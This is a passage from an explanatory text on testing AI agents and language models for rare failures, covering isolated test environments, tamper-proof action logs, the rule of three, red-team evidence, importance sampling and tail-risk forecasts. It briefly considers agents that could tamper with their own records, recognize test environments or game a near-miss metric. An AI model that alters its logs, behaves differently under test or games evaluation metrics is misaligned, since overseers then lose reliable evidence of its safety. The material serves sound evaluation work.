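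Whichever account is right, the agent in the database test should have no route to the scorer or to the other withheld companies. The referee can load one company at a time onto separate machines, let the agent finish, and shut it down. Only then should the referee copy the disks to another system and run the restoration script there, so that the simulated company contains no scorer while the agent is working. The referee should also erase the agent's memory between companies, so that it cannot carry what it learned in one into the next.

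The record of what the agent did needs the same protection, because the referee relies on it to tell a mistake from a deliberate deletion. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents did small coding tasks in a sealed environment with no network access. The researchers recorded every action and kept the record outside the environment, where the agents could not alter it.

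Cutting off the network makes a simulated company less realistic, since few real companies have servers that can't reach a software vendor. The referee could supply imitation vendor sites and update services inside the sealed system. The agent might recognize a poor imitation, which would make the score less reliable. That risk is still better than letting an unreleased agent connect to real companies when it has permission to delete data.

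## What a test without failures can show

Suppose the firm improves its database agent and the referee draws 30 new companies. This time the agent completes all 3,000 episodes without losing a record. The firm wants to know how high the agent's failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a loss in one episode. If the episodes are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The firm can rule out any p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out satisfies

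(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Kaur calculates that if none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174.

For 3,000 episodes without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below 0.1%, because that also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. At a rate of 0.1%, the firm should expect 10,000 losses in ten million jobs. To lower the limit to one in a billion, it would need three billion episodes without a failure.

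### Thirty companies or 3,000 episodes

The episodes are not independent, because each company has 100 of them, with the same backups and file names. If all the episodes in a company succeed or fail together, the firm has only 30 independent observations, and the limit is about 3/30, or 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%).

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of trials by

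1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of episodes per company, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of episodes within a company are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree.

| ρ | Effective number of trials | Upper limit on the loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate here and prefers a statistical model of the dependence. With either method, the firm needs a value for ρ, which it can't estimate from a test without failures because every company had the same outcome. The firm could estimate ρ from an earlier agent that lost data, but the new agent's failures might cluster differently.

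The 10% limit doesn't depend on ρ. The firm should count companies instead of episodes and report that the agent's chance of losing data somewhere in 100 jobs at a new company is at most about 10%. The loss rate per job can't be higher than that. The firm could have used the same 3,000 episodes to run ten jobs at each of 300 companies. A test without failures would then have put the limit at 1%, though for ten jobs at a company instead of 100, and the referee would have had to build ten times as many companies.

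Published results can be ambiguous about what they count. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response from it. That rate matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

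Even the 10% limit assumes that the referee drew the withheld companies from the same distribution as future customers, which the referee didn't try to do. Each withheld company has four settings that neither team had seen, while a real customer might have none or nine. The limit is probably too high if real customers are more familiar than the test companies, but it could be far too low if many of them share an arrangement that the referee left out.

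### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur's July 2026 preprint is mainly about how much a test without failures should shift someone's belief from one possible failure rate toward another. Kaur, the only author, works at a security company's research laboratory. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check it themselves. Most of the preprint's harm rates are assumptions.

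Call the worse rate p₁ and the better one p₀. The referee used the same method to calibrate the test, with one company as the trial. After n clean trials, the odds that the model is the worse one change by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n.

This factor is called the likelihood ratio.

In Kaur's main case, the test has 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and the two models have failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The worse model would pass without a failure 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time, a ratio of about 0.77. Someone who thought the two models equally likely before the test should, after seeing no failures, give the worse one a 44% chance, only slightly less than the original 50%.

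The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A test with no failures is only 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so a 50% chance that the model has the higher rate falls to about 7%. Even one harmful answer would be evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to give about five.

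That is little reassurance in a high-stakes setting, where both rates are far too high. Kaur compares a model with one that is half as harmful because safety reports most often claim reductions of that size. The firm needs to distinguish an agent that fails once in a thousand jobs from one that fails once in a billion. If 520 independent jobs produce no failures, the odds that the firm has the worse agent are multiplied by 0.59, which is still weak evidence. One failure among those jobs would multiply the odds by almost 600,000.

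Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a chosen ratio τ:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀).

In the following figures from Kaur, the better model always fails half as often as the worse one.

| Worse model's rate | Trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
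| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur would choose the column by comparing the harm from two possible mistakes, releasing an unsafe model and delaying a safe one. If the first is 100 times as harmful as the second, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, a test without failures has to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100 to justify release.

Any limit on the number of trials therefore sets a failure rate below which a clean result can't provide the required evidence. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't even halve the odds of the worse rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur advises developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks for such rare harms and to rely on other kinds of evidence. For the database firm, this minimum rate is much higher if each company counts as one trial. With at most 300 companies, it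 is a loss at about one company in 217.

The calculation applies to whatever the test counts as a failure, so the firm could count a more common event, such as an episode in which the agent destroys all but one copy of a record. A test could show much more about these near misses than about real losses. The firm would still need a reason to think that an agent with fewer near misses also has fewer real losses, which might not be true of an agent trained to stop at the last copy.

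Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than setting an upper limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time. Redwood had the same problem when it compared its classifiers on ordinary stories.

### What a red team's failure to break the model is worth

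The same formula works for a red team if p₁ and p₀ are replaced by its chances of finding a failure in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one. Kaur calls these q₁ and q₀. An acceptable model may still fail under a sufficiently determined or far-fetched attack, so q₀ needn't be zero. Kaur illustrates the difference with two invented red teams:

| | Chance of breaking an unsafe model | Chance of breaking an acceptable model | Odds of "unsafe" after one clean campaign | After five |
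|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 90% | 10% | 9 times lower | 59,049 times lower |
| Second team | 90% | 85% | 1.5 times lower | 7.6 times lower |

The two teams have the same success rate against unsafe models. When the first team finds nothing, the model is probably acceptable, because the team would rarely have missed an unsafe one, whereas the second team may find nothing just because it performed poorly that week. One clean campaign by the first team provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in Kaur's main case. A red team's ability to tell safe models from unsafe ones therefore matters more than its success rate.

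A red-team campaign counts as one trial, however many inputs the team tries, because each attempt builds on the previous ones. A second trial requires a new campaign, with different people or a different random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

To measure q₁, a developer needs a model that is known to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but rarely report how often their red teams break them. The firm could give the referee's two reference agents, the careless one and the careful one, to several red teams without saying which is which. It should also include some agents with faults the red teams have never heard of, because a team that always catches an agent that skips its backup checks may rarely catch one that misreads calendars.

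The measured q₁ will be too high if the new agent's faults are harder to find than the reference agent's. In the extreme case, a model fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and no red team can succeed against either the unsafe version or the safe one. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, even after a thousand clean campaigns.

### Looking where failures are likely

Random testing spends nearly all its trials on inputs that the system handles easily. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 paper from DeepMind, describes an early way to avoid this:

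1. While the agent trains, record each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Use these records to train a second network that predicts the chance of failure from a given start.
3. Draw many possible starts at random, and run the finished agent only from the one that the predictor rates as most dangerous. Repeat until the agent fails.

The predictor learns mostly from earlier, weaker versions of the agent because the finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples.

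The researchers tried the method on a simulated car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The guided search typically found a fall in 33 episodes. For the car, it found a crash in five episodes, while random testing needed about 1,000.

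To estimate how often the agent fails, the researchers used importance sampling, which corrects for the extra tests on dangerous inputs. If the test draws inputs from Q and deployment draws them from D, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ [D(x) / Q(x)] × c(x),

where c(x) is 1 if the agent fails on x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of the database agent's jobs involve backups on the same disk as the live data, and the agent loses data on one in a thousand of these jobs and on no others. In 100,000 ordinary test jobs, the firm should expect one loss. If the referee makes half of the test jobs same-disk jobs instead, the firm should expect 50 losses, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The expected weighted total is still one loss in 100,000 jobs, but the estimate is now based on about 50 observed losses instead of one.

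With this guided method, the researchers could estimate a failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, using 14 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. They also used it to choose among 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. In random tests, 36 of the 50 never fell, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among the 36. The guided method picked an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

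This works only if the finished agent fails in roughly the same ways as its predecessors. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous starting condition as safe, the test will rarely try it, and the estimate will often be too low. A predictor trained on the 20 companies shown to the teams would have had no file dated 2569 in its training data.

### Estimates for language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a 2024 paper from the Alignment Research Center, studied the problem in small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish text. The researchers chose tokens that ranked first at rates between one in 100,000 inputs and one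 in a billion. They found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They looked for words that made the target token more likely, tested inputs containing more of those words, and reweighted the results. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method estimated the target token's probability as the share of them that would produce it.

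The two importance-sampling methods were the most accurate, followed by the method of recombining activations. A simple bell-curve estimate did barely better than giving the same answer for every token. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the output. The paper gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, yet it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. A red team faces the same difficulty with the RSA-2048 model, which is why the Center is interested in methods that don't search for inputs.

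Importance sampling did less well in a later test on the same benchmark. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs it often found no examples and so gave an estimate of zero. The 2024 researchers had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer testing a real model wouldn't know.

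Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an event requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened, its probability is one in a million. The method starts with a set of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats this until the copies produce the token. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept in each round.

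When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, the new method did better than the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as recombining activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate. A firm worried about catastrophes would probably prefer it for that reason. The new method made some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to its assumptions about what typical activations look like. Both studies also concern single tokens from tiny models, which are very different from an agent carrying out a long task such as rearranging backups.

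*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It concerns the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. Researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they took only its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

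To avoid drawing 10,000 samples every time, the researchers altered the model's activations to make it less safe. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. The results matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the method can estimate a chance of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The database firm could use a similar method to estimate how often its agent would lose data on a particular job, if it already had the job.

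### Forecasting from a clean test

A test without failures can still reveal a risk if the testers measure how close each input came to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues do this with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. If the database agent loses data twice in a thousand replays of a job, a single run would pass 99.8% of the time, but the replays would expose the problem.

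Their forecast concerns the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they find that it roughly follows a power law,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−8), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10^(−6). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the most dangerous in 100,000. That last query would produce the harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts, although a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have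 produced no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits one curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* presents its estimates partly as a replacement for such proxy measurements.

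The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the line can be extended to billions of queries, which seems plausible but would be hard to check before a release. The forecast also depends on the ten highest values in a small sample, so it can change a lot from one set of queries to another.

### When nobody knows the deployment distribution

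All of these methods require testers to know the deployment inputs, or at least to be able to sample from them. The DeepMind researchers drew their tracks and body positions from known distributions. The experiments on small language models used random strings whose exact make-up the researchers had chosen. The method for fixed requests takes the request as given. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and leave distribution shift to later work.

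In the same-disk example, the referee weighted each loss by 0.02, assuming that same-disk jobs make up 1% of deployment. If that assumption is wrong and they make up 10%, the weight should have been 0.2, and the agent will lose ten times as many databases as the firm predicted.

Some conclusions don't depend on the mix of inputs. A loss on one plausible job shows that the agent can lose data, however rare that job is. Its failure rate on same-disk jobs is still one in a thousand, as long as the same-disk jobs in deployment resemble those in the test. An agent that does better than its rival on every kind of job will also do better on any mix of them. But the overall failure rate, the expected number of losses and the limit from the rule of three all depend on the mix.

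The firm can recover part of this if it can limit how much deployment differs from the test. One measure is the largest gap between the probabilities that D and Q give to any set of inputs, known as the total variation distance. If this is at most t, then

p_D ≤ p_Q + t.

For example, if t is 2%, the limit of 10% from the clean test becomes 12%. This correction is reasonable for common failures but useless for rare ones, because the sum can't be lower than 2% even if the agent never fails on the test distribution.

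A limit on ratios is better for rare failures. Suppose no input is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, except for a share s of deployment inputs that the test may not cover at all. If the agent might fail on every one of those, then

p_D ≤ w × p_Q + s.

Rare failures on covered inputs now stay rare, since w only multiplies them. The firm can estimate the uncovered share s without running the agent, by checking the set-ups of the last 300 customers to sign up. If all of them fall within the range of the test, the rule of three puts s below about 1%, provided that later customers resemble these. With w equal to 2, the 10% limit becomes 21% (2 × 10% + 1%). Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the firm can be only 90% confident in the combined limit.

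To promise fewer than one loss in a billion jobs, the firm would need s to be below one in a billion, and no survey of customers could establish that. The firm could instead use ordinary software to compare each customer's set-up with the list of tested settings and send anything unfamiliar to an engineer. Then s would include only the differences that the software doesn't check. The software would flag a company that keeps its backups on an unusual disk, but it would flag the Thai calendar only if somebody had thought to include the calendar in the comparison.
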